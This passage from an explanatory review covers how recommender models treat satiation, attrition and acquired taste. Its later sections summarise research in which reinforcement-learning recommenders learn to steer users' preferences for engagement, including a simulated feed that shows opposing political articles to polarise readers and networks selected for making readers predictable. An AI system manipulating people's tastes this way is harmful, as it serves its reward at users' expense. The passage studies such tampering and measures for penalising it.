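| 4 | B | 0.875 | 1 | B | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 5.375 | | | 5.75 |

The two orders first differ at the third step, where B would bring in 1.125 and A only 1, so the greedy policy shows B again. Showing A instead would make B worth 1.5 at the fourth and last step. Under the greedy policy, B is worth only 1 by then, the same as A, so the policy gains 0.125 at the third step but loses 0.5 at the fourth.

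No order of the two items beats 5.75, though B, A, B, B equals it. Playing A first or last doesn't help, because a break from B only raises the response to B if B is shown both before and after it. When the items were alike, the greedy policy rotated them because the item the viewer was tired of was always the worse choice to show next. Here B is still the better choice even when the viewer is tired of it, so the policy never gives the response to B time to recover.

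The loss is about 7%, and it doesn't disappear over a longer run. With the same two items and no fixed end, greedy play settles into a repeating cycle of four showings of B and one of A, which averages a reward of about 1.09 per step. Repeating B, B, A averages about 1.15.

Avoiding this loss also takes very little foresight. A policy that plans two steps at a time chooses B, B and then A, B, which is the best order. Leqi and colleagues tried the same idea on five unequal items over 30 steps. Computing the full plan took 1,610 seconds, whereas planning in windows of up to 15 steps took less than 2 seconds and collected a similar total. For the four-step case, however, their theorem guarantees only that a greedy policy loses no more than 7, far above the actual loss of 0.375.

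All of this assumes that the service knows *b*, γ and λ for each item. If it doesn't, it has to estimate them. Leqi and colleagues propose showing the viewer each item many times in a row, fitting the satiation curve to the responses, and only then planning what to show. Measuring satiation this way would itself bore viewers, since with five items and 400 steps they would see each item about eleven times in a row.

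Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, avoid the long opening phase in a related model. They prove that a short block of recommendations, played repeatedly, comes close to the best fixed schedule as long as the influence of old recommendations fades. Their algorithm picks a promising block, plays it, updates its estimates and picks again, so it collects reward while it learns. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, whereas the regret of an earlier method that explored first grew with the two-thirds power. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 1,000 compared with 10,000 over a million steps.

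### Taking a tired viewer for an indifferent one

The same four showings also illustrate the problem with treating tastes as fixed. After the greedy run, the log contains four responses to B: 1.875, 1.375, 1.125 and 1. A system that models the reward as fixed treats the differences as noise and averages the responses to get 1.34.

That number is more than a quarter too low for someone who comes back rested, who would get 1.875 from B, and too high for someone who stays for a fifth showing, who would get 0.94. If the catalogue has a third item that is reliably worth 1.5, the system will rank it above B when the viewer returns the next day, although the rested viewer prefers B.

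Collecting more data of the same kind makes the estimate worse. After twenty showings of B in a row, the average is 0.975, below A's base reward of 1. The system would estimate that this viewer likes A better, even though it has recorded every response correctly and the viewer's underlying taste, given by the two base rewards, has not changed.

The estimate also depends on the schedule. Under the better order, B's three responses are 1.875, 1.375 and 1.5, which average 1.58. Two services could show the same items to the same person and reach different estimates of what that person likes, only because one left a gap between showings.

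In this model, a system can correct the error by recording when it showed each item and fitting a satiation curve rather than an average. It can then recover the base reward from responses that satiation has lowered. Noise makes this slower, and Leqi and colleagues prove that the errors in their estimates shrink with the square root of the number of observations. The original error therefore comes from a false assumption about the viewer, since the responses in this model fall exactly as enjoyment falls.

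### When watching outlasts enjoyment

Suppose enjoyment follows the same equations as before but watch time doesn't fall with it. In this invented variation on the four-step case, which Leqi and colleagues don't consider, the viewer watches 1.875 units at every showing of B and 1 unit at every showing of A, perhaps because the next clip starts automatically and stopping takes effort.

Even if the service predicts watch time perfectly and plans all four steps together, it will show B four times if its goal is to maximise watch time. Total watch time will be 7.5 units, and the viewer's enjoyment will be 5.375. The order B, B, A, B would raise enjoyment to 5.75 but lower watch time to 6.625.

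The planner chooses the same four showings as the greedy policy, but for a different reason. The greedy policy chose them because it doesn't look ahead from the third step to the fourth. The planner does look ahead, but the viewer's fatigue isn't part of the total it maximizes. A longer horizon doesn't help either. Over a long run, showing only B yields 1.875 of watch time and 0.875 of enjoyment per step, while repeating B, B, A yields 1.58 and 1.15. The watch-time planner gains 18% in viewing and reduces the viewer's enjoyment by about a quarter for as long as the viewer stays.

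Planning therefore corrects for a short horizon but not for a measure that misses satiation entirely. The measure doesn't have to be perfect, though. Replacing the third B with A lowers base reward by 0.875 and avoids 1.25 in satiation. If watch time falls by some fraction of the fall in enjoyment, the swap raises total watch time whenever that fraction is above 0.875 ÷ 1.25, or 70%. Above 70%, the planner picks the best order for the viewer even though its measure understates satiation, while below 70% it goes back to showing B every time. The threshold is specific to this example, but it suggests that a service would need to find out how much of a drop in enjoyment shows up in its engagement data.

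### Viewers who leave

A viewer who has stopped enjoying the programme may also close the app, and the lost visit lowers measured engagement. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) model this possibility in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*. In their model, the system recommends a category of article, and the viewer clicks with probability *P*. A viewer who clicks always stays for another recommendation, while one who doesn't click leaves for good with probability Λ.

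The chance of losing the viewer in any round is Λ × (1 − P), so a visit that consists of one category lasts 1 ÷ [Λ × (1 − P)] rounds on average, and:

expected clicks per visit = P ÷ [Λ × (1 − P)]

In a hypothetical example, celebrity gossip gets a click half the time, but half of those who don't click are annoyed enough to leave. Science news gets a click 40% of the time, and only a fifth of those who don't click leave. A greedy policy shows gossip and averages 2 clicks per visit, while showing science news would average 3.3.

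This model has no satiation, since *P* stays the same however many articles the viewer has read, yet a service that plans over a short horizon loses 40% of its clicks. Greedy recommendation was therefore safe in the model by Anwar and colleagues both because tastes were fixed and because no recommendation could end the series.

Planning may also reveal the viewer's type. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with two types of viewer and two categories, in which every viewer leaves after the first recommendation they don't click. The first type, 40% of viewers, clicks on category 1 with probability 0.5 and on category 2 with probability 0.4. For the second type, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.39. Category 2 is the better first recommendation, with a 39.4% chance of a click against 36.8% for category 1. But the first type is slightly more likely than the second to click on category 2,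 so each click there raises the probability that the viewer belongs to the first type, and therefore the chance of a click on category 1. The optimal policy switches to category 1 at about the seventh recommendation.

Ben-Porat and colleagues use the example to prove that no fixed choice is optimal. The example also shows that the gain over a fixed choice can be tiny. Always showing category 2 yields 0.65027 clicks per viewer, and the optimal policy adds about 0.00001, because few viewers are still there by the seventh recommendation.

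Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, object that such models make departure permanent and assume that the items that earn the service the most money are also the ones that keep viewers there. In their own model, each item affects revenue and the viewer's experience separately, and the two effects may be in opposite directions. The viewer's experiences add up to a level of satisfaction, which determines how likely the viewer is to be there at the next step. Viewers who have left can come back, but a parameter called friction makes their return less likely.

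A service that maximises revenue in this model will give up some revenue now to keep viewers satisfied, as long as their extra visits make up for the loss. Friction, which makes lost viewers harder to win back, reduces the service's revenue but can increase the time people spend with it, because the service has a stronger reason not to annoy them. Calvano and colleagues mention competition as one source of friction, because a viewer who has left for a more absorbing rival is less likely to return.

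This partly solves the problem of the viewer who watches B out of inertia. If dull evenings make that person less likely to open the app next week, a service that plans far enough ahead will eventually detect some of the missing enjoyment in its own engagement figures, but only the part that affects return visits. Where habit brings people back regardless, the service has no more reason than before to show A. Calvano and colleagues also leave out satiation, since in their model an item adds the same expected amount to the viewer's satisfaction on its twentieth showing as on its first.

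### What the theorems need, and what "reward" means in them

The models disagree about more than how fast people get tired. They also use the word "reward" for different things.

| Model | What a showing changes | When greedy play is optimal, if the system knows the rewards | What the reward stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | The item's reward, permanently | Always | Clicks, or the effect of an advertisement |
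| Pike-Burke and Grünewälder | The item's reward, until it recovers | Not in general | The customer's experience and the firm's profit |
| Papadigenopoulos and colleagues | The item's reward, until it recovers | Not in general | Engagement, as clicks or time |
| Leqi and colleagues | A satiation level for the item | When all items are alike | Enjoyment |
| Ben-Porat and colleagues | Whether the viewer stays | Not in general | Clicks |
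| Calvano and colleagues | The viewer's overall satisfaction | Not in general | Revenue, with experience counted separately |

Dean and colleagues, who compare several of these models, define the reward as either the viewer's feedback or the viewer's utility. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a proof about the best order for clicks is also a proof about the best order for enjoyment, provided that enjoyment obeys the same equations. Ben-Porat and colleagues note in a footnote that taking a reader's utility to be the number of clicks would leave their model unchanged. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025), a later model of viewer departure, defines the reward as engagement.

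A model with a single reward can represent a gap between what is good now and what is good over the whole run, but not a gap between engagement and value, because it uses one number for both. Leqi and colleagues prove that rotation is best for enjoyment, but a service can apply the theorem only if it can observe enjoyment after each showing. If the service gives their algorithm watch time instead, the algorithm will correctly plan for watch time, but the theorem won't establish whether anyone enjoyed what they watched.

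The remaining assumptions are easier to relax. In the rebounding model each item satiates separately, so ten pizzas from one restaurant don't reduce the viewer's appetite for a rival's pizza. Leqi and colleagues give almost the same example of what their model leaves out. Hwang and colleagues address this by giving the viewer a hidden state that every recommendation alters, so that one cookery video can lower the response to all the others. Their model requires the influence of past recommendations to fade at a steady geometric rate, and the response to be a simple product of the state and the current recommendation. Real fatigue may well have thresholds that a linear model misses, as when someone enjoys six episodes and is then suddenly sick of the whole series.

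Leqi and colleagues chose the satiation parameters for their experiments themselves, and Hwang and colleagues tested their algorithm on two synthetic cases, so neither set of numbers comes from viewers. In one of Hwang's cases, the influence of a recommendation takes about 13 steps to fall by half, and in the other, 70% of it is gone after a single step. The algorithm beat the older one in both cases, and the margin grew in the case where influence lasted longer. A service would need to know which case its own viewers resemble before it could judge whether planning is worth the effort.

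In most of these models, exposure lowers the response, and rest either restores it or has no effect. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder's example of a series is an exception, because a viewer who stays away too long loses interest, but even there the system needs only the time since the last episode. Leqi and colleagues leave for future work the case in which an item's reward grows with each showing, as it does for a loyal customer or for someone who spends years learning to like opera.

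## Models of slowly acquired taste and self-confirming predictions

Satiation models don't fit someone learning to like opera, because for a while each performance raises the response to the next. The psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect in 1968. In one case he cited, a student attended a university course inside a black bag, and the other students were hostile at first but later became friendly, as Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) recount in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*.

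As people hear a piece of music repeatedly, their liking for it follows an inverted U, rising to a peak and then falling. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne explained this pattern by two simultaneous processes. Familiarity makes the music more pleasant, while tedium builds up with overexposure and eventually outweighs that effect.

Support for this curve is broad but uneven. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) reports that an analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found an inverted U overall, but the opposite shape for sounds. It also cites a review in which 50 of 57 studies of musical preference were compatible with the inverted U. The review counted studies that found only a rise or only a fall as compatible, on the reasoning that they had observed only one side of the peak, but a theory that fits a rise, a fall or both is hard to refute.

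Economists separately developed their own account of how enjoyment rises with exposure. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1988) proposed that past consumption builds up a stock, called consumption capital, and that a larger stock makes further consumption more enjoyable. For example, a listener who has heard fifty operas enjoys the next one more. Their standard model leaves out tedium, so more familiarity is always better.

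### A rule for taste that follows exposure

Curmei and colleagues turn mere exposure into a rule that a simulation can use:

new taste = (1 − α) × old taste + α × item shown

A viewer's taste and an item are both lists of numbers, and the viewer's rating of the item depends on how well the two lists match. Each showing of an item moves taste toward it by a constant fraction, α, of the remaining distance. If α is 0.1, ten showings of one item leave 35% of the original distance (0.9¹⁰), so taste has moved 65% of the way to the item. After twenty showings, it has moved 88% of the way.

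Suppose a listener's taste is 1 for rock and 0 for hip-hop, and a service plays ten tracks of pure hip-hop. Under this rule, the listener's taste for hip-hop rises to 0.65, but their taste for rock falls to 0.35, even though nothing has put them off rock. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, object that a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. They also point out that the rule has no peak, so it covers only the rising half of the inverted U. In their model, repeating a song changes only the listener's relation to that song, and the effect of each hearing fades with time.

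Curmei and colleagues' second rule models hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after a change. At every step, taste drifts a fixed fraction of the way back to a baseline. If exposure pulls with a strength of 0.1 and the baseline with a strength of 0.01, the taste of a listener who hears only hip-hop will settle 91% of the way from the baseline to hip-hop. Once the music stops, half of that shift disappears in 69 steps.

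This describes a passing enthusiasm quite well but boredom poorly. In several of the experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite, people's enjoyment of a song or a painting fell while they were exposed to it. In the equation, however, the drift is the same whether the service plays the song all day or never.

Curmei and colleagues don't think a basis in psychology is enough to justify a model, so they also check whether it predicts plausible behaviour. They simulate a viewer with several kinds of recommender and look at where the viewer ends up. They criticise an earlier model as implausible because it lets repeated recommendation increase interest without limit, and they prove that their own rules keep taste within bounds. They also consider it implausible for a viewer to consume almost nothing but one type of content, though their mere-exposure rule comes close to predicting this. Under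 a greedy policy, the viewer's taste converges on whichever item the service keeps recommending, and the viewer never tires of it. Such a check can rule out a bad model but can't establish that a model is good, and they didn't compare their rules with data from a service.

They did find a case in which engagement and variety are both misleading measures. They started with a policy that favours high-scoring items but chooses partly at random. For a viewer with fixed tastes, no other policy offers more variety at the same level of engagement. They then altered it to recommend only items in the direction the viewer's taste had just moved. The altered policy does worse when tastes are fixed, but when tastes follow exposure it raises both engagement and variety, because it keeps moving the viewer's taste around the catalogue. An engineer who checked only those two measures would approve the change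 without learning that it works by changing the viewer's taste.

### A trial that ends too soon

Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto restores the falling half of the curve in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste", published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. In his summary, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, he imagines a recommendation algorithm controlling all music discovery in 1978. The algorithm recommends some early hip-hop to listeners used to disco and funk. They respond coolly because an unfamiliar sound takes several listens to appreciate, so the algorithm stops promoting hip-hop.

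Knight identifies two ways a service could make this mistake. One is a short horizon, which affects even a service that understands perfectly how taste develops. In an invented example, a listener's overplayed favourite is worth 0.5 per hearing. A new style is worth 0.2 at the first hearing and 0.1 more at each later one, up to a maximum of 1. The new style's total value catches up with the favourite's at the seventh hearing.

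If the listener hears the new style once a month, its total takes seven months to catch up with the favourite's. A three-month trial ends with totals of 0.9 for the new style and 1.5 for the favourite, so the service drops the new style. After a year, the totals would have been 8.4 and 6. The service predicted the trial's result correctly and made the best choice for those three months. Knight argues that this mismatch is typical because services usually run tests for weeks or months, while people take years to develop a taste for a genre.

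### Accurate predictions from a false assumption

Engagement depends partly on how well the listener already knows the style, so the other mistake is to treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality.

Suppose the value of a style to a listener depends on its share of everything they hear. A style they have never heard is worth 0.2. The value rises steadily to 1 at a 20% share, stays there up to 50%, and then declines to 0.5 at 100%. These invented numbers give an inverted U with a flat top. Funk and hip-hop both follow this curve, and the listener has so far heard only funk.

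The service plays only funk, gets 0.5 per play, and predicts 0.5. It tried hip-hop once, got 0.2, and predicts 0.2. Both predictions are right and will stay right as long as the service acts on them. But if it divided the plays evenly, each style would be worth 1 and the listener would enjoy the music twice as much. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the predictions are accurate only because the service's choices keep producing the data that confirm them.

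In the satiation models, a service could correct a similar misreading by reanalyzing its log to account for when it had shown each item. That won't work here, because the log contains no responses from this listener at a stage when hip-hop was familiar. A longer horizon doesn't help much either. A service that models quality as fixed predicts that the twentieth hearing will go like the first, so it predicts no benefit from persisting through the early ones. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports Knight's proof that such a service's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero.

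Dolan also describes a variant that Knight calls "straddling", in which the service alternates between a good item it has overused and a poorer one. Suppose the alternative to funk is background music that is always worth 0.7. The service plays funk until its value drops below 0.7, switches to background music, and switches back when funk recovers. It settles at about 80% funk, the share at which funk is also worth 0.7. The listener then gets 0.7 from everything, the same as from background music alone. An even split would give 0.85, but the service measures both items as equally good, so it doesn't rest funk for longer.

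In these examples, the service would make both mistakes even if engagement matched enjoyment at every play.

### Why some noise helps and too much does harm

Knight finds that a less accurate recommender can leave listeners better off. In simulations averaged over a thousand runs, he adds random errors to the service's predictions. Long-run welfare (the listener's total enjoyment, with later enjoyment discounted) first rises with the size of the errors and then falls.

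To see how this happens in the funk example, suppose the catalogue contains ten items: funk, hip-hop and eight that are worth nothing to this listener. Without errors, funk always has the highest predicted score. With moderate errors, hip-hop, the runner-up, sometimes scores highest. With very large errors, the ranking is close to random, and most plays go to the other eight items. The shares below are invented, and the values come from the curve above.

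| Prediction errors | Funk | Hip-hop | Poor items | Average enjoyment per play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Moderate | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.76 |
| Large | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.60 |
| So large that ranking is random | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.12 |

Moderate errors help in two ways. Funk is played less often, so each play is worth 0.75 instead of 0.5, and funk produces more total enjoyment with three-quarters of the plays than it did with all of them. Hip-hop also gets enough plays to become familiar, and each of those is worth 1. In this example, the new taste for hip-hop accounts for about three-quarters of the gain, and playing funk less often accounts for the remainder.

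Beyond that point, additional errors do little except bring in more poor items, because funk is already fully rested at 40% of plays and hip-hop was already familiar at 20%. When the ranking is random, the listener doesn't hear either style often enough to keep appreciating it fully, and each falls to 0.6 per play.

The table keeps the shares constant, so it understates the effect of accidental showings. A service that kept learning would detect hip-hop's new score of 1 and start to promote it. Dolan reports that the benefit of noise is clearer in Knight's model with three or more items, where accidental showings can expose listeners to an unfamiliar item often enough that they begin to appreciate it.

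Noise is still a crude remedy. With the same curve and catalogue, a service that divided its plays evenly between funk and hip-hop would deliver 1 per play, well above the 0.76 from moderate errors. Errors help only because the service is wrong about how taste works or isn't looking far enough ahead. Knight therefore recommends that services evaluate content over a longer period, model familiarity as a result of their own past choices, and explore deliberately.

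### How fast tastes really form

Knight's work is theoretical and uses no listening data, so its relevance to real services depends on the shape of the curve and how quickly people move along it. They move along it quickly for individual songs. Sguerra and colleagues examined logs from the streaming service Deezer for 125,000 people who had each encountered at least one newly released track 40 times within two months. The researchers counted a play of at least 30 seconds as a sign of interest. In their fitted curve, interest in the new tracks peaks at the twelfth exposure. Interest in classic rock albums, which most listeners would already have known, only declines.

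A three-month trial would have captured that whole cycle. The fitted rise is also very small. By the published equation, the chance of listening rises from about 79% at the second exposure to just under 80% at the twelfth, then drops to about 75% by the fortieth. Sguerra and colleagues say the equation follows the data only roughly, so the true rise may be larger. But a listener wouldn't lose much if a service gave up on a song too early because of a difference that small. Knight's argument needs tastes that start low and take years to grow. Tastes for whole genres may develop that way, but two months of logs can't show whether they do.

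The people in this sample had also chosen to keep coming back. *Ex2Vec*, by the same researchers, sorted listeners by how often they had encountered a new song. Interest rose and then fell among those with 17 or more encounters, but only fell among those with 5 to 16. The second group might have come to like the song if they had kept listening, as Knight's model implies, or they might have stopped because they were never going to like it. We can't tell which from a log of what people chose to play.

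Exposure may not win people over to things they dislike. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) found that when people smelled the same odours in several sessions, their ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours but not for unpleasant ones. This may not apply to music, because a listener can learn to follow a rhythm in a way that nobody learns to follow a smell. Still, Knight told Dolan that hip-hop at first sounded "abrasive and off-putting" to many rock listeners, and if they actively disliked it, more plays alone might not have changed that.

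The history of hip-hop also supports Knight's model less than it first appears to. As he says, radio stations avoided the genre for years, yet it grew anyway, starting from block parties in the Bronx. His model assumes that the service controls everything a listener hears, but people also hear music through friends, clubs and film soundtracks. The more of this outside exposure a listener gets, the less likely the service's false predictions are to become self-confirming. Knight's more recent example is superhero films. In 2025, for the first time since 2011, none of them took more than $700 million worldwide. Audiences may have seen too many of them, but weaker films would also explain the low takings.

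### Aiming for novelty instead of stumbling on it

Some evidence from real behaviour supports Knight's premise that unfamiliar material does badly at first. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports that readers consistently preferred articles that were redundant and less diverse. But how badly unfamiliar material does seems to depend on how far it is from what the person knows.

*When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026) describes a recommender built around that distance. Its curiosity score is highest for items moderately far from what the viewer has already watched. The best distance differs from item to item, depending on how much the viewer knows about similar items and how adventurous their recent viewing has been. In 2021, Li and Tuzhilin added this score to the production system of a large Asian video service and tested it for a month on 516,201 people. The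 click rate rose by 2.75 percentage points, the share of recommendations watched to the end by 1.97 points, and viewing time by about 0.7 minutes per recommendation.

So a service can gain engagement within weeks by deliberately introducing new material. This is good evidence against the idea that exploration has to reduce engagement in the short term, but much weaker evidence about acquired taste, because Li and Tuzhilin measured only engagement over one month and didn't test whether anyone came to like a genre they had previously avoided. Their score also rests on the assumption that people aren't curious about things they know nothing about, so it would be low for a style with no connection to the viewer's history. For most funk fans in 1978, hip-hop might have scored well, since its DJs were building it from the drum breaks of funk records, while opera would have scored lower.

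Unlike random errors, planning for acquired taste also raises the problem of steering. A service that plays someone hip-hop because it calculates that ten plays will make them a fan is trying to change their taste. The altered policy that Curmei and colleagues tested does the same to raise its numbers. Knight's far-sighted service and that policy could recommend identical sequences. They differ in whether the listener ends up better off, and someone has to decide whether to judge that by the listener's earlier tastes or their acquired ones.

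### Taste as learning in a whole market

In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) take up that problem with a broader model, which includes social influence and gatekeepers such as festivals as well as the service and listeners in Knight's. Like Knight, they treat musical taste as learned, with each encounter shifting the balance between the comfort of the familiar and the reward of the new. They build on active inference, a theory from cognitive science that people make choices both to get what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty.

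Di Matteo and Sacco predict from simulations that algorithmic curation suppresses the variety of what people listen to once it passes a sharp threshold. Knight's results suggest that a moderate amount of noise helps, but if there is a threshold, the same amount might do little in a heavily curated market and a lot in one close to the threshold. Di Matteo and Sacco also predict that listeners with more cultural capital, roughly their knowledge and experience of the arts, will resist the narrowing better. In their model, the music that artists produce also becomes more alike when strong curation combines with strong pressure to conform, an effect that a model with a fixed catalogue can't represent.

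They compare the model with the music markets of Italy, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These countries can illustrate the theory, but they differ in language, size and broadcasting as well as in curation, so the comparison can't isolate what the algorithms contributed.

The two models differ most in how the harm could be detected. In Knight's model, a listener who hears nothing but funk gets bored, and a survey about enjoyment could detect that. Di Matteo and Sacco argue that listeners adapt to an impoverished selection through the same learning that could have widened their tastes, so their choices no longer reliably show how well the market serves them. A survey may not help in that case, because someone who gave up on hip-hop after a third record can truthfully report that they don't miss it.

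## Simulations: shifts a recommender causes and shifts that would happen anyway

A simulation can run the same viewer under two different recommenders and compare where the viewer's tastes end up, which helps separate shifts a recommender causes from shifts that would have happened anyway.

Suppose the readers of a news service become more partisan over a year. The owner may have told the engineers to make them so, which is manipulation in the ordinary sense and doesn't need a clever algorithm. Or, without anyone intending it, an algorithm trained to collect clicks over many months may have learned that partisans click more reliably, and it now picks articles partly because they make readers more partisan. Or the algorithm may pick whatever is most likely to get the next click, and the reading changes people as a side effect. The readers could end up with the same opinions in all three cases.

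Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a test that separates steering from side effects. They imagine training the same algorithm in a world where recommendations have no effect on taste. If it would make the same recommendations there, any change in the readers is a side effect; otherwise, the algorithm is exploiting what they call user tampering.

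Taken literally, the test also classifies some welcome behaviour as tampering. In the earlier example with items A and B, a planner gives the viewer a break from B so that they enjoy it more at the fourth showing. Without satiation, the planner would show B every time, so the break counts as tampering. Giving someone a break from an item and turning them into a partisan both involve choosing an item for its effect on later responses, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

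### Why looking further ahead creates the incentive

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of decisions. In a recommender, the reward is usually engagement, which depends on the viewer's taste at that moment. If a recommendation changes that taste, it also changes every later reward.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos. The first one he sees brings a reward of −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one brings 100. The total reward is therefore −100 after one video, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans one step ahead doesn't show Bob the videos, while one that plans three steps ahead does. The total counts the later rewards in full, although Bob would have objected to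 them before he changed.

They prove a more general result for cases where a taste can change once and can't change back. If the changed viewer brings in more reward per step in the long run, then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. In an invented example, a viewer's present taste yields 0.5 clicks per visit and another taste would yield 0.6, perhaps because the catalogue serves it better. Changing the taste takes 20 visits at only 0.3 clicks each, a loss of 4 clicks, which the extra 0.1 per visit makes up over the next 40 visits. The change therefore increases total clicks only if the horizon is longer than 60 visits, so an optimal system would make it with a horizon of 100 visits but not with one of 50.

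This is awkward, because planning further ahead was also the way to stop a greedy policy from wearing out a viewer's interest. Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon puts slow kinds of influence out of reach and leaves others too little time to increase the system's reward. But it also makes the system favour clickbait, which earns a click now and loses trust later. A longer horizon may prevent this, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that YouTube's stated gains from reinforcement learning were fractions of a percent of watch time. Those figures don't measure how much of the gain, if any, came from changing viewers.

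### A news feed trained only to predict clicks

The incentive can take effect even when no part of the recommender plans ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulates a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type then become more or less loyal to the service, depending on how much the top article interests them. Their interest in that type of article also rises slightly, whatever it was before.

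The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it gets better at predicting readers or because it makes them more predictable. But each network learns only from its latest errors, so it can't learn that an article shown today will make readers easier to predict tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner doesn't respond to it.

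They then added an outer loop called population-based training. Twenty networks run side by side, each in its own copy of the service. After every ten steps, the program replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. A network that happens to make its readers more predictable is now more accurate and gets copied, even though it does no planning.

Over 20 trials, the outer loop made the networks accurate sooner and made readers' interests change faster and further. Above about 60% accuracy, networks with the outer loop changed their readers more than equally accurate networks without it. At lower accuracies, these networks changed their readers less, so only fairly good predictors seem to have benefited from the incentive.

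Some of the change came from who visited rather than from shifts in anyone's taste. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience, because the most loyal type visited more and more often. An analyst who looked only at the average reader would see a large shift in taste even if no individual's taste had changed.

Engineers can't assume that a system set to count only the current reward will ignore later ones. In a second experiment, Krueger and colleagues gave learners with this setting the chance to give up half a point now for a whole point at the next step. The learners should have declined. Without an outer loop, the basic learners almost always did, but with an outer loop and a large population, they often made the trade. A standard learning method with no outer loop also made the trade most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from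 a specially chosen starting point.

Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among the copies of the environment, so that if a learner acted to raise later rewards in one copy, the next learner received them. This largely worked in the simple test but not in the news simulation. They suggest that the copies in the news simulation had become different enough that the best recommendations for one audience no longer suited the next.

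### A political feed that learns to provoke

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their recommender an explicit long horizon. Each simulated user receives 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking left-wing ones tends to rise, up to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users react the same way to left-wing articles, and centrists don't react. This rule simplifies the findings of studies in which seeing opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

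The recommender uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each choice in each situation. Its only inputs are the number of articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. Training uses five kinds of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing.

With left-wing users, the trained system showed centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the users' leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, though these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the users now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists mostly what they already preferred. Nobody had programmed this sequence, and the system also applied it to kinds of users that weren't in its training data.

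Provoking users can get a recommender many more clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article by 1.25. Three of them would raise that chance from 40% to the 75% maximum. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while three right-wing articles followed by 27 left-wing ones would get more than 20.

Yet a much cruder policy did about as well as the trained one in the simulation. It recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the provocative strategy even though a safer one earned similar rewards. But about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side. With the same invented numbers, those three would raise the crude policy's total to about 16 clicks,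 so it may have done well partly by accidentally polarising people.

These users also never get tired of left-wing articles. If they lost interest after fifteen in a row, polarising them would produce less engagement, and the system might get more from a user with varied tastes.

### Learning how tastes move, then penalising the change

In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how tastes change, but a real service doesn't know how its users' tastes change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning this from records of what people saw and chose.

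First, a neural network uses a person's history to estimate their present taste. The researchers can't observe taste directly, so they train the network on people's choices. They assume a formula that turns a taste and a set of options into a probability of choosing each option, then adjust the network until its estimated tastes predict the choices people made. If the formula is wrong, the estimated tastes may be wrong too, although in their tests the method still worked when the formula was moderately wrong.

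Next, the network predicts what would happen under a recommender that nobody has used yet. The program gets a set of options from the new recommender, simulates a choice, adds both to the history and estimates the viewer's taste again. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how tastes would spread out or converge. The forecast can only be as accurate as the records it is based on. A change in behaviour can also come from a system detecting a taste that the viewer already had, a possibility that *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines in a live service.

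The last step compares the forecast with shifts that the designers consider safe. Carroll and colleagues use two standards. One is the taste the person started with. The other is the natural shift, which they approximate with random recommendations. They train the new recommender to maximise a sum:

score = engagement judged by current taste + engagement judged by initial taste + engagement judged by natural taste

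All three terms are scores for the same viewing. If a recommender has led someone to like items they would once have disliked, the first term is high and the other two are low.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. The researchers made users with tastes around 80 and 270 degrees choose less randomly, so that they are easier to engage. The table gives total engagement over a session for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

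| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural taste | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

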